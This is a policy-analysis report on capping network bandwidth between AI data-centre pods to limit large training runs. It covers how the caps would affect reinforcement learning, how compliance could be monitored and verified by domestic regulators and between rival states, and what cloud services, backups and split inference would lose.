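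Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's programming test, where its base model, the Chinese Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on another public test is less clear. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it but 73.0 according to its developer. Additional pretraining on code also contributed to the gains, and Cursor does not separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning. Even so, the run shows that a company can do reinforcement learning on a very large model across continents and produce a competitive product.

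### What the proposed caps would do

The table shows how long one update of the weights would take to enter a pod under three of the proposed caps. The times for Composer 2 are based on the assumption that "a handful" means five gigabytes.

| Update | Size | Lucid Computing (125 megabytes/s) | Sarbakysh and Moskvin, hard limit (1 megabyte/s) | Scher and Thiergart (0.125 megabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
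| 7 billion parameters, changes only | 0.14 gigabytes | 1 second | 2.3 minutes | 19 minutes |
| INTELLECT-2, all weights | 62 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 17 hours | 5.7 days |
| Composer 2, changes only | 5 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 83 minutes | 11 hours |
| A trillion parameters, changes only, by Hugging Face's figure | 22 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days |

A training step in INTELLECT-2 lasted about 22 minutes. If Composer 2's steps were the same length, Lucid Computing's cap would not delay it. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit, an update would take almost four steps to arrive. The pod would use those weights until the next update arrived, so its attempts would be up to eight steps out of date. That is the upper end of the range that Miahi and Belilovsky cite as recommended. Scher and Thiergart's cap would delay each update by about 30 steps, well beyond that range.

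A strict cap would thus obstruct reinforcement learning on the largest models, though by a much smaller margin than pretraining. The margin would be even smaller for tasks where each attempt takes hours, as in some programming, because steps would last longer and a delay of 83 minutes would matter less. However, Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Train High, Ship Low*, found that a model learning from a stronger one got noticeably worse when they refreshed its weights only every few updates.

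Strict caps restrain the trainer more effectively. A trainer that outgrows one pod has to exchange gradients, or DiLoCo-style updates, with other pods. Miahi and Belilovsky believe they are the first to show that DiLoCo works for reinforcement learning on language models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they reduced the updates from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes, and the trainers computed for 50 seconds between exchanges. Lucid Computing's cap would add a 14-second wait, so the chips would still compute 78% of the time. At 1 megabyte per second, the wait would be half an hour and the chips would compute less than 3% of the time.

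That confines the trainer to one pod. A pod of 128 H100s performs about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. If other pods used 4.5 times as much compute to generate attempts, the whole run would use about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three quarters of what DeepSeek-V3 took. The pod's 10 terabytes of memory would be just about enough to train a model with a trillion parameters. A strict cap therefore still limits the size of a reinforcement learning run, but a developer could considerably change an existing model within that limit.

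Fine-tuning can need even less communication. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers freeze the model's weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used an adapter of 139.5 megabytes, about 4% of the model's size. They compressed each update to 2.2 megabytes, or 1.6% of the adapter's size, which would take 18 seconds to send under Scher and Thiergart's cap. With compression, the model solved 81.6% of a set of logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% without it. These are small models and narrow tasks. Li and colleagues also note that very small adapters are enough for some reinforcement learning but not for some continued pretraining, so LoRA helps more with improving a model than with building a new one.

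Some supporters of limits on links between data centres doubt that the limits would slow reinforcement learning much. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they leave both to future work.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning

How much this gap matters depends on how large a part of training reinforcement learning is. Public figures are scarce, but they suggest that its share has grown quickly. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing firm's blog post, Cursor disclosed that it had used more computing power on reinforcement learning for an earlier model, Composer 1.5, than was used to pretrain its base model. The post also says that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same base. If so, comparing Composer 1.5 with Composer 1 isolates the effect of reinforcement learning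 better than the comparison for Composer 2 does, because no additional pretraining was involved. The score on Cursor's own test rose from 38.0 to 44.2, and on Terminal-Bench from 40.0 to 47.9. Part of this gain may come from a new technique that lets the model summarise its own work during long tasks.

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of improvement to later training stages alone. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but expects total training compute to start growing again. OpenAI might therefore have made much of the same visible progress during those 18 months even if a cap had stopped it from pretraining new models.

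Such progress might not last long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the shift away from larger pretraining runs and argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

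### Experiments that fit in one pod

Most research computing does not go into final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI found this to be true of OpenAI and of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their costs while preparing to go public. The estimates are rough, since they assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, and that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. But the pattern is the same at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

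There seems to be no public figure for the share of this research that would fit in one pod. It could be large, because a pod can do a lot in a short time. In one week, 128 H100s perform

128 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP,

about half of what INTELLECT-1 took. A campus with 500,000 H100s could run some 3,900 experiments of that size at once, and no cap between pods would slow them. Developers could use them to find better training methods, data and reinforcement learning tasks, all of which would help improve existing models. They could not check whether a result holds at the scale of the largest runs, which is one purpose of the bigger experiments, so research on new base models would suffer most.

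### What this means for a limit

A link limit may stop companies from making new base models but not from improving the ones they have. A government that wants to prevent only a much larger model might accept this, but one that wants to halt the growth of AI capabilities would need a second rule for training on existing models.

MIRI's draft treaty limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. A single pod of 128 H100s would exceed that limit in about 23 days, and a bandwidth cap would not reveal this. Regulators could also restrict how often new weights may enter a pod. A service may run the same model for weeks, whereas reinforcement learning replaces the weights every step or every few steps, so the procedure for loading models matters as much as the everyday bandwidth cap.

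A limit on new base models would achieve less if reinforcement learning can greatly improve old ones. Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of additional pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. This suggests that a freeze on pretraining would eventually hold back reinforcement learning too. But Cursor also found that reinforcement learning improved both the average result and the best of several attempts, which suggests that it does more than make a model reliable at what it could already do.

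Researchers could measure the limit of these gains by training one openly released base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, say from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and testing it on tasks outside the training set. If the scores levelled off early, a cap that stopped only pretraining would still slow progress considerably. Researchers could also repeat the runs with weights 4, 16 and 64 steps out of date to find out how strict a cap has to be. They could do this inside one data centre by delaying the updates.

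The share of small experiments is easier to find out, because the companies already have the data. If job records like those Dean and Larsen describe also included the number of chips each job used at once, a company could publish the fraction of its research computing that ran on 128 chips or fewer. It would not have to disclose what any experiment was about.

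## Whether the limits could be enforced and verified

A cap on the links between pods works only if a regulator can check compliance and act on violations. Operators first declare their sites and the links between their chips. The regulator then sets a limit, the operators install equipment that enforces it, and inspectors check both the equipment and the traffic.

### Declaring the links and choosing a limit

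The declaration has to cover every connection that leaves a pod, including the networks that engineers use to manage servers, because an undeclared link has no cap. Undeclared sites would be handled separately, through a chip register. Links are easy to leave out. For example, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a monitor that counted traffic on each server's main network card and on the connections between the chips inside it, but not on management networks or other network cards. They would require the operator to vouch that the monitor covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. In the weakest version the operator only promises this, while in a stronger version a security chip in the server signs the readings cryptographically.

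A regulator could compare the declaration with records that cloud providers already keep for billing and fraud detection. Ansari lists chip-hours, types of chip, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use, and he thinks this kind of monitoring could be deployed now. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out companies that run their own chips.

So far, the only ways to choose the limit are to calculate it from public figures, as in the proposals above, or to find it by experiment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose theirs by running several workloads and looking at the graphs. They want a more accurate way to calculate the limit, because otherwise somebody has to run every kind of workload for a long time before setting a number.

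### What the prototype measured

The prototype had two nodes in Microsoft's cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a link of 100 gigabits per second. For training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. They split the parameters across both nodes, which increases traffic between them. For inference, they generated text, images and five-second videos.

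| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 gigabytes/s |
| DiLoCo training, synchronising every 500 steps | None most of the time, with spikes of 150–200 megabytes/s |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 kilobytes/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes/s |

Ordinary training thus produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because the chips computed for longer between transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe image traffic as roughly an order of magnitude below training traffic, but in their measurements the two differ by a factor of about 3,000. Based on these results, they propose 1 megabyte per second as both an alarm trigger and a hard limit.

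DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a training run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each exchange of updates caused a spike in traffic far above the trigger level. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their mechanism withstands basic attempts at evasion, including DiLoCo.

However, this was a test of an alarm, and they report no DiLoCo run under an enforced cap. Their totals allow a rough estimate of what a cap would have done:

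10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second ≈ 83 minutes

10 terabytes at 1 megabyte per second ≈ 116 days

100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second ≈ 28 hours

Under the cap of 1 megabyte per second, the ordinary run would take about 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours, which is only about 20 times as long as the ordinary run without a cap and well short of the slowdown of about 100 times that Sarbakysh and Moskvin want. They also tested only a basic version of DiLoCo. The 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B would shrink the 100 gigabytes to 0.7 gigabytes, which would take 11 minutes to send. The tested model is small, and the same cap would be a bigger obstacle to training larger ones. Still, the prototype is better evidence that a monitor can catch a careless violator than that the cap would stop a careful one.

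Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many limitations of their tests. They used four chips, far fewer than a production service uses, and the connections between chips inside each node were about 20 times slower than in a normal training cluster. Each model fitted on one or two chips, and they left out common techniques for speeding up inference.

A limit of 1 megabyte per second is reasonable for a node with two chips but would be far too low for a large pod that serves images. The prototype reached 700 kilobytes per second while generating one image every two seconds. A pod of 128 chips generating images at the same rate per chip would send at least 22 megabytes per second.

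The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a short burst of data could pass between readings. A second alarm, for transfers totalling more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, partly made up for this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that more precise monitoring would be considerably harder to build. A hard limit avoids the problem because it slows every transfer, whether or not the monitor records it.

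### Moving the limit into hardware

The most serious reservation is that the operator could easily falsify the readings, because the software runs on its own machines. A separate device is harder to tamper with. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of a single server tray in a rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are programmable network cards with their own processors and memory. Because the card enforces the limit, an operator can't remove it just by changing the server's software. But the operator still has the card and might replace or reprogram it, so inspectors would have to control its software and seal it in place.

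Lucid Computing would put the limiter at the edge of the pod. Two rival parties could each build a limiter and install them so that all traffic passes through both. The slower device then sets the speed, so neither party has to trust the other's device to enforce the limit.

Limiters also need physical protection. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Cameras, enclosures around the servers and random inspections would then make later changes hard to hide. The company has not fully worked out the physical security. It plans to build a prototype of its design for outside testing.

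Data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction, could also help enforce the limits. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres that use them to protect models from theft by the most capable states. They could also hinder training across pods, which needs traffic in both directions because each pod has to send its own updates and receive the others'. A diode would suit one-way traffic, such as loading a model, but it could not replace the limit on a pod's main connection, which has to carry requests in and answers out. RAND says that operators could build such data centres today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security and emergency response, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them impractical for many other uses.

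### Loading a model through the limit

A strict cap needs an exception for loading models. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 terabyte, so at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit loading it would take

10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading even their small models exceeded the limit, although inference afterwards stayed below it. They suggest three remedies. A monitor could judge traffic by its total over a longer period, which prevents false alarms but doesn't speed up loading through a hard cap. The rule could allow infrequent bursts at full speed, as Scher and Thiergart's physical switch does every 48 hours. This is simple, but anything can cross the boundary while the link is open. The strictest remedy is to send the weights through a server that checks them first.

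Such a controlled exception could work as follows:

1. The operator registers each permitted model with the regulator by submitting a fingerprint of its weights. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
2. To load a model, the operator copies the weights to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The server computes the fingerprint and compares it with the registered one.
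4. If they match, the server sends the weights into the pod over a fast one-way link and records the time and amount.
5. The pod's other connections remain capped throughout.

At 400 gigabits per second, sending a 1-terabyte model takes 20 seconds, so a single server could load it into all 3,900 pods of a campus with 500,000 H100s, one after another, in about 22 hours.

Pods could not use this link to train together, because a pod cannot send anything out through it and another pod's update would not match a registered fingerprint. The exception would also slow reinforcement learning, which produces new weights at every step. If the regulator accepted one new version of a model per week, a pod could receive 14 versions in 100 days, whereas a run of that length has about 6,500 steps at INTELLECT-2's pace of 22 minutes per step.

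A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the registered one, but not how the model was trained. The regulator would therefore need a procedure for admitting new models. In the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a reader suggested that a ban on training across data centres might also stop companies from moving a finished model to a site better suited to inference. The author replied that checking inference and checking training are different problems, and would start with inference, relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

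The checking server also has access to the complete weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A domestic regulator could probably run such a server under ordinary confidentiality rules, but a rival government's inspectors could not expect the same trust.

### What recomputing outputs adds to a count of bytes

Counting the bytes that leave a pod does not reveal what they contain. If a pod has an allowance large enough for images but serves only text, it could use the rest to send training updates, and the total would still look normal. Inspectors can detect this by recomputing a sample of the pod's outputs on separate chips. Training updates disguised as answers would not match the recomputed outputs, nor would answers from a different model.

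*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft about verification between rival states, describes how to do this without handing over the data:

1. A network tap copies the traffic on a link and computes fingerprints of it.
2. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a secure facility on its own site, where any alteration would show up as a different fingerprint.
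4. Computers in the facility examine the data and repeat the computations.
5. The verifier learns the result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, and nothing else.

*Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by Cankaya, describes a related design that repeats the work on an isolated copy of the operator's system and taps both the original and the copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) makes clear that the fingerprints from either design are only raw evidence. Somebody still has to check that the records are correct and decide whether the rules allow the work they describe.

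The sample can be small. If the verifier rechecks a share p of the records and the operator has falsified n of them, the chance that every false record escapes is

(1 − p)^n.

If the verifier rechecks one record in 10,000 and the operator falsifies 50,000, the chance that none of the falsified records is rechecked is about 0.7%. To hide a large training run, the operator would have to falsify many more records than that. The calculation assumes that the verifier picks records at random, that the operator cannot predict which ones, and that the taps capture all the traffic.

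Recomputation would also make reinforcement learning harder to hide. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that the attempts a model generates during training might not match the declared model's outputs.

Fingerprinting the packets on a fast link takes a lot of computing power. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests at 400 gigabits per second, a common speed between racks. A link at that speed carries 595 million packets per second if they are as small as possible. At that rate, 64-bit fingerprints would be too short, because two different packets would probably share one within about nine seconds. With 128-bit fingerprints, this would take more than 1,000 years.

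A server with 32 processor cores kept up with the full 400-gigabit-per-second link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, a realistic size for AI traffic, but not when they were very small. A data processing unit could fingerprint only about 162 gigabits per second. This does not count against using one as a limiter, which only has to hold packets back. Putting a server on every link would take a lot of space, so Amodo Design intends to try smaller, specialised chips. Links of 1.6 terabits per second, four times the speed in the tests, are already coming into use.

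The cost of network taps depends mainly on where they are installed. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the boundary of a data centre cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's total cost, and taps inside it about 0.2 to 1.5%. A one-gigawatt site costs roughly $24 billion on Epoch AI's figures, so boundary taps would cost less than $2.4 million and internal taps about $50 million to $360 million. A tap records traffic at its own level of the network and traffic going higher up, but can miss communication that stays below it, so boundary taps would miss a training run inside the site.

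A bandwidth cap makes tapping easier because it limits how much traffic must be stored. At 1 megabyte per second, a pod can send at most 86 gigabytes a day, so the operator could store all of it at little cost. Even Lucid Computing's limit of 125 megabytes per second allows under 11 terabytes a day, compared with 4,300 terabytes on a full link of 400 gigabits per second. Lucid Computing therefore presents its cap as a first phase, with taps and recomputation to follow.

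Recomputation does not always give exactly the same output for the same input, partly because AI chips may add numbers in a different order. Lucid Computing warns that developers might have to redesign their models and software to remove these differences so that honest operators do not fail the check. Recomputation also requires extra chips, which someone has to pay for.

An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data or repeating the work in front of inspectors. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that recent analyses describe such proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models.

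### Inspection at home and between rivals

A domestic regulator can manage with weaker technology because it can legally demand records, question engineers under oath and fine a company that lies. The United Nations brief lists human audits and protection for whistleblowers as ways to verify claims about AI, alongside software and hardware. Audits and whistleblower protections work much better in a country where employees can safely report their employer.

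In an agreement between rival states, a government may help a company cheat, employees who report it risk prison, and the inspectors may be spies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore assumes that each side has the best hackers in the world and trusts no complicated device made by the other. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to the draft they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

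Its solution is to let both sides inspect only the simplest parts, which contain no software: glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre, one-way links, and enclosures. Either side could remove one at a moment's notice and take it apart in a laboratory. For everything more complicated, each side uses its own device and the two compare results.

Closer inspection gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Checking a cap reveals little beyond traffic volumes and the layout of the chips, whereas recomputation uses the model's weights, users' requests and the model's answers. In the draft's design, this data stays on the operator's site, but some information could still leak. For instance, if one side can deliberately cause a fault, each fault could pass one bit to the other side. The draft proposes that the two sides agree on an allowance for faults, and either side would become suspicious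 if faults exceeded it.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, as in international nuclear inspections, instead of equipment that nobody can defeat. This standard is more realistic, but it requires cameras or guards, since a broken seal is useful only if somebody sees it. It also doesn't address channels that nobody knows to look for, some of which might not use the network.

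Attackers could also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site and, according to the draft, could practise in secret on copies of it. Several independent layers of safeguards make this harder, because an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once, every time.

### How ready the methods were

Research on these methods was growing but young. More than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May 2026 to discuss recomputation, sensors, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs. The table shows the state of each method in August 2026.

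| Method | State | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own records | In routine use for billing | Coverage of privately owned chips, proof against false records |
| Software monitor | Tested on four chips by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Protection against false readings, tests on production systems |
| Limiter on a network card | Prototype by Amodo Design | Tests by attackers, protection of the card |
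| Limiter at the edge of a pod with random routing | Design by Lucid Computing | A working version, tests by attackers |
| Controlled exception for loading models | Outline only | A working version, a checking server that both sides trust |
| Taps with fingerprinting | Laboratory tests at 400 gigabits/s | Smaller devices, faster links, protection against tampering |
| Recomputation of samples | Designs and early research | Reliable matching of outputs, a secure facility |
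| One-way links | Proven technology, according to RAND | Adaptation to this purpose |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Impractical for the largest models | Much lower cost |

A domestic regulator could have started with the first two immediately and added sealed limiters as they became available. Two rival states could not have relied on anything in the table without further development. Ansari similarly finds that, of 20 hardware methods, the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The draft proposes building the equipment from parts already on sale so that governments could install it within weeks or months. That may be feasible for the taps, but nobody has yet tested a complete system against a capable attacker.

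### Responding to a breach

When an alarm goes off, the regulator first has to find out whether it reflects a real violation. A campus with 3,900 pods produces about 34 million hourly readings a year. If one in a million is a false alarm, inspectors will have about 34 to investigate at that campus each year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would collapse if each side treated every technical fault as cheating. But if faults are common, a cheater can pass off a real violation as a fault.

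The draft therefore calls for tests before deployment to learn which faults are typical, and for agreed steps in which the operator discloses progressively more until the cause is clear. It does not specify what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. For a bandwidth cap, the operator might first explain a traffic spike, then provide job records for that hour, and then let inspectors examine the limiter and recompute some of the pod's stored traffic.

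The time available depends on the threshold. If a campus with 500,000 H100s had no limits at all, at 40% utilisation it would perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

It would reach 10^24 FLOP, the prohibition threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than an hour and a half, 10^25 FLOP in 14 hours, and Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in 29 days. An inspector who relies on monthly reports could therefore arrive after the run has finished. At the lower thresholds, people could not respond quickly enough, so the limiter would have to cut the connection automatically if anyone disturbed it.

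Penalties matter because no system detects every violation. The draft borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine of $1 billion deters a company only from violations worth less than $100 million. A domestic regulator can raise the fine, prosecute executives or close the site. No regulator has that authority over a rival state, so the other side can only impose sanctions, resume its own training or threaten harsher measures. Only a very high chance of detection would deter a state that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military advantage.

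## What cloud services and research would lose

How much legitimate work a limit would disrupt depends mostly on where it applies. Much of the data companies send between sites moves between storage servers and never reaches an AI chip, so a cap at the edge of each pod would not affect it. Cutting the fibre between sites, or capping all traffic in and out of them, would stop or slow much of it.

### What companies send between their sites

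*Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs Express Backbone, the private network that joins its data centres around the world. Meta sorts the traffic into four priority classes. The highest carries what the infrastructure needs to keep working, and the lowest carries bulk jobs such as archiving and offline AI training. Training, checkpoints (saved copies of partly trained models), data storage and inference have all added to the load, and demand has grown faster than Meta can lay fibre and install equipment.

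Companies publish traffic growth more often than traffic volume. Meta's *AI Impact on Backbone*, a summary of a conference talk, says the company expected AI traffic to stay mostly inside data centres, but that copying data between regions, keeping it up to date and serving models across regions raised backbone traffic by 30 to 50%. Converge Digest's *Meta’s Networking @Scale* (2024) dates the talk to September 2024 and reports that the backbone's capacity had grown by 30% a year for five years. *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) reports that traffic between Google's sites grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025.

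Meta is also building a separate AI Backbone to join sites into larger training clusters. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025) says that the connection between just two of these sites is twice the size of the global backbone the company built over ten years. A regulator could order Meta to disconnect the AI Backbone and keep the older network, which would spare nearly all its other services. But the older network could still easily carry the traffic from ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. That training needs about 1 terabit per second in each direction, and one pair of fibres carries 51.2 terabits per second with Meta's current equipment.

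A cap on all traffic at the edge of a site would close this route but also slow the copying of data. Koley and Singh calculate that sending a petabyte (10^15 bytes) at 100 gigabits per second takes 22.2 hours. It would take 93 days at 125 megabytes per second, the cap that Lucid Computing proposes for a pod, and nearly 32 years at 1 megabyte per second. Nobody proposes caps that low for a whole site, but a site-wide cap high enough for such copying would also allow a great deal of training.

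Such copying can also look like low-communication training. Help Net Security's *AI traffic is getting bigger, louder, and less predictable* summarises measurements from early 2026 by Backblaze, a storage company. AI companies move data in large bursts between a few endpoints, and Backblaze suggests that traffic may then stay low until the next dataset update or training cycle. Groups of chips that exchange model updates every half hour also produce bursts. An inspector who sees only the volume and timing of transfers would struggle to distinguish nightly copying of new data from training across sites.

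### Backup and recovery

Operators also need spare capacity for failures. Meta plans its backbone so that important traffic still gets through after the worst single failure, which leaves some capacity idle on a normal day. A regulator who set a site's cap slightly above its average traffic would remove that reserve. The reserve can already be thin. Iqbal and colleagues report that situations in which the next major failure could have made Meta lose high-priority traffic became ten times as common between June 2021 and July 2022.

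The law requires some copying between sites. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation SCI requires stock exchanges and clearing houses to maintain geographically diverse backup systems. After a wide-scale disruption, these should allow critical systems to resume within two hours and trading to resume by the next business day. The security rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to keep exact, retrievable copies of electronic patient records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, to keep a second processing site far enough away that one event would not disable both.

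None of these laws requires private fibre or a minimum speed. A limit would put an operator in breach only if the remaining connection were too slow to keep the second copy current. Suppose a depository's records change at 10 megabytes per second and a rule caps its site at 1 megabyte per second. The backup would fall about 780 gigabytes further behind every day. Legislators could avoid this by exempting sites without AI chips.

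A cap at the edge of AI pods would rarely conflict with these duties, since ordinary record-keeping doesn't run on AI chips. The exception is a critical service that depends on a language model, such as fraud checks at a bank. Loading a large model through a strict cap would take days, so the operator would have to keep a copy loaded at the second site or use an approved procedure for loading it faster. Once the model is loaded, a sudden doubling of requests would not push traffic over the cap, because a pod's text traffic is limited by how fast its chips can process tokens, and a regulator would set the cap to allow for chips running at full capacity.

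### Moving work between regions and providers

Companies have begun to move AI work to wherever electricity is available. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues tested this in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) with two Oracle data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with 80 H100s running the same 32-billion-parameter model. They report that when they limited the power of the chips in Ashburn for three hours, a load balancer moved 10% of the inference traffic to Chicago. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The requests came from a benchmarking tool rather than real users, and several of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the control software.

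In *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, Bernhard and Yardimci (2026) routed requests between two regions according to the carbon emissions of each local grid, and every request reached a machine. They work for a company, Solyx AI, and say that a short test on two sites cannot show how much carbon the method would save.

Neither kind of shift needs a fast link, because both regions already have the model and only text moves. A cap that leaves room for text inference would therefore allow both. Operators can also help the grid without moving any work. In another test, Williams and colleagues cut a London cluster's power use by about 30% within 40 seconds.

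Moving a half-finished training run is much harder. At 8 bytes per parameter, the state of a run for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 5.4 terabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second could transfer that in under two minutes, but under a cap of 1 megabyte per second the transfer would take two months. The operator could instead pause the run until power returned, but its chips would sit idle.

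Some customers keep their data with one cloud company and rent AI chips from another. Google Cloud sells these customers private connections to Amazon's cloud, and its range of connections goes up to 3.2 terabits per second. A ban on new fast links between sites would directly affect these customers. It would have little effect on customers who only send prompts to several regions. *KVCompass* (2026), for example, describes a system that sends each request to whichever region has already processed the beginning of the same prompt.

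| Traffic | Strict cap at the edge of the site | Strict cap at the edge of AI pods |
|---|---|---|
| Copies between storage servers | Much slower | Unaffected |
| Recovery of ordinary services | Slower, perhaps unlawfully so | Unaffected |
| Recovery of AI services | Works if the model is already loaded | Works if the model is already loaded |
| Moving text requests to another region | Works if the cap reflects the number of chips | Works |
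| Moving a half-finished training run | Weeks or months | Weeks or months |

### Splitting one request between machines

Large services increasingly use different machines to read a prompt and to write the answer, so their inference sends much more than text across the boundary. The case for a cap rests on the assumption that inference sends little more than text.

A model reads a prompt all at once in a phase called prefill, which mainly needs fast arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode, which mainly needs fast memory. An operator who gives each phase its own machines can choose suitable chips for both and adjust their numbers separately. But the prefill machines must send the whole key-value cache to the decode machines before the answer can continue. This cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that each layer of the model computes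 for every token and uses when processing later tokens.

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number. Counting both keys and values, one token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes.

*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) gives the same figure for Llama 3.1 70B. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, produces a cache of about 33 gigabytes.

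| Link | Time to send the cache |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits/s, inside a data centre | 0.7 seconds |
| 125 megabytes/s, Lucid Computing's cap | 4.4 minutes |
| 1 megabyte/s, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit | 9 hours |
| 0.125 megabytes/s, Scher and Thiergart's cap | 3 days |

The text of the same prompt, at two bytes per token, is 200 kilobytes and would cross the 1-megabyte-per-second link in a fifth of a second. The cache is about 160,000 times as large. Sarbakysh and Moskvin base their limit on a 100,000-fold gap between training and inference, so moving caches across the boundary would use up the margin. They say they did not account for key-value caching.

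Long prompts are common in some uses, and Yoon and Yu cite records of 4,300 sessions with AI programming assistants in which the median step had 66,700 tokens of context but only 1,100 new ones. If the machine chosen to write the answer lacks the earlier cache, the whole cache has to move there. Among steps that require this, the median needs 28.6 gigabytes per second from each chip while the model reads the new text, compared with about 1 gigabyte per second per chip for Llama 3.1 405B's gradients when 128 chips share one copy of the model. Services may also keep caches in remote storage, and *Lynx* (2026) puts the time to fetch one at over half a second per request even at 400 gigabits per second.

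### Which boundaries would matter

Caches become a problem only if the boundary separates the machines that read from those that write. In Yoon and Yu's simulated clusters, the two groups occupy separate racks, so a cap around each rack, as Lucid Computing proposes, would separate them. A cap around a single server would do the same in many services. A pod of 128 H100s, by contrast, has room for both groups. At four chips per copy, it can hold 32 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the operator can assign some to reading and the rest to writing.

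The operator would lose flexibility. In data from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba that Yoon and Yu cite, which writing machine in a group was least busy changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute periods. Operators of large services therefore prefer to send each request to whichever machine is free. With a cap between pods, they could do this only within the pod that already had the user's cache, and a busy pod could not use machines in an idle one.

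If a conversation did have to change pods, nobody would wait nine hours. The service would send the text and compute the cache again. For 100,000 tokens this takes about

2.7 × 10^16 FLOP / (4 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 17 seconds

on four H100s at 40% utilisation. (About half of the computation is the usual two operations per parameter per token, and the rest comes from comparing tokens with one another.) A delay of 17 seconds would annoy a user, but it is tolerable if it happens rarely.

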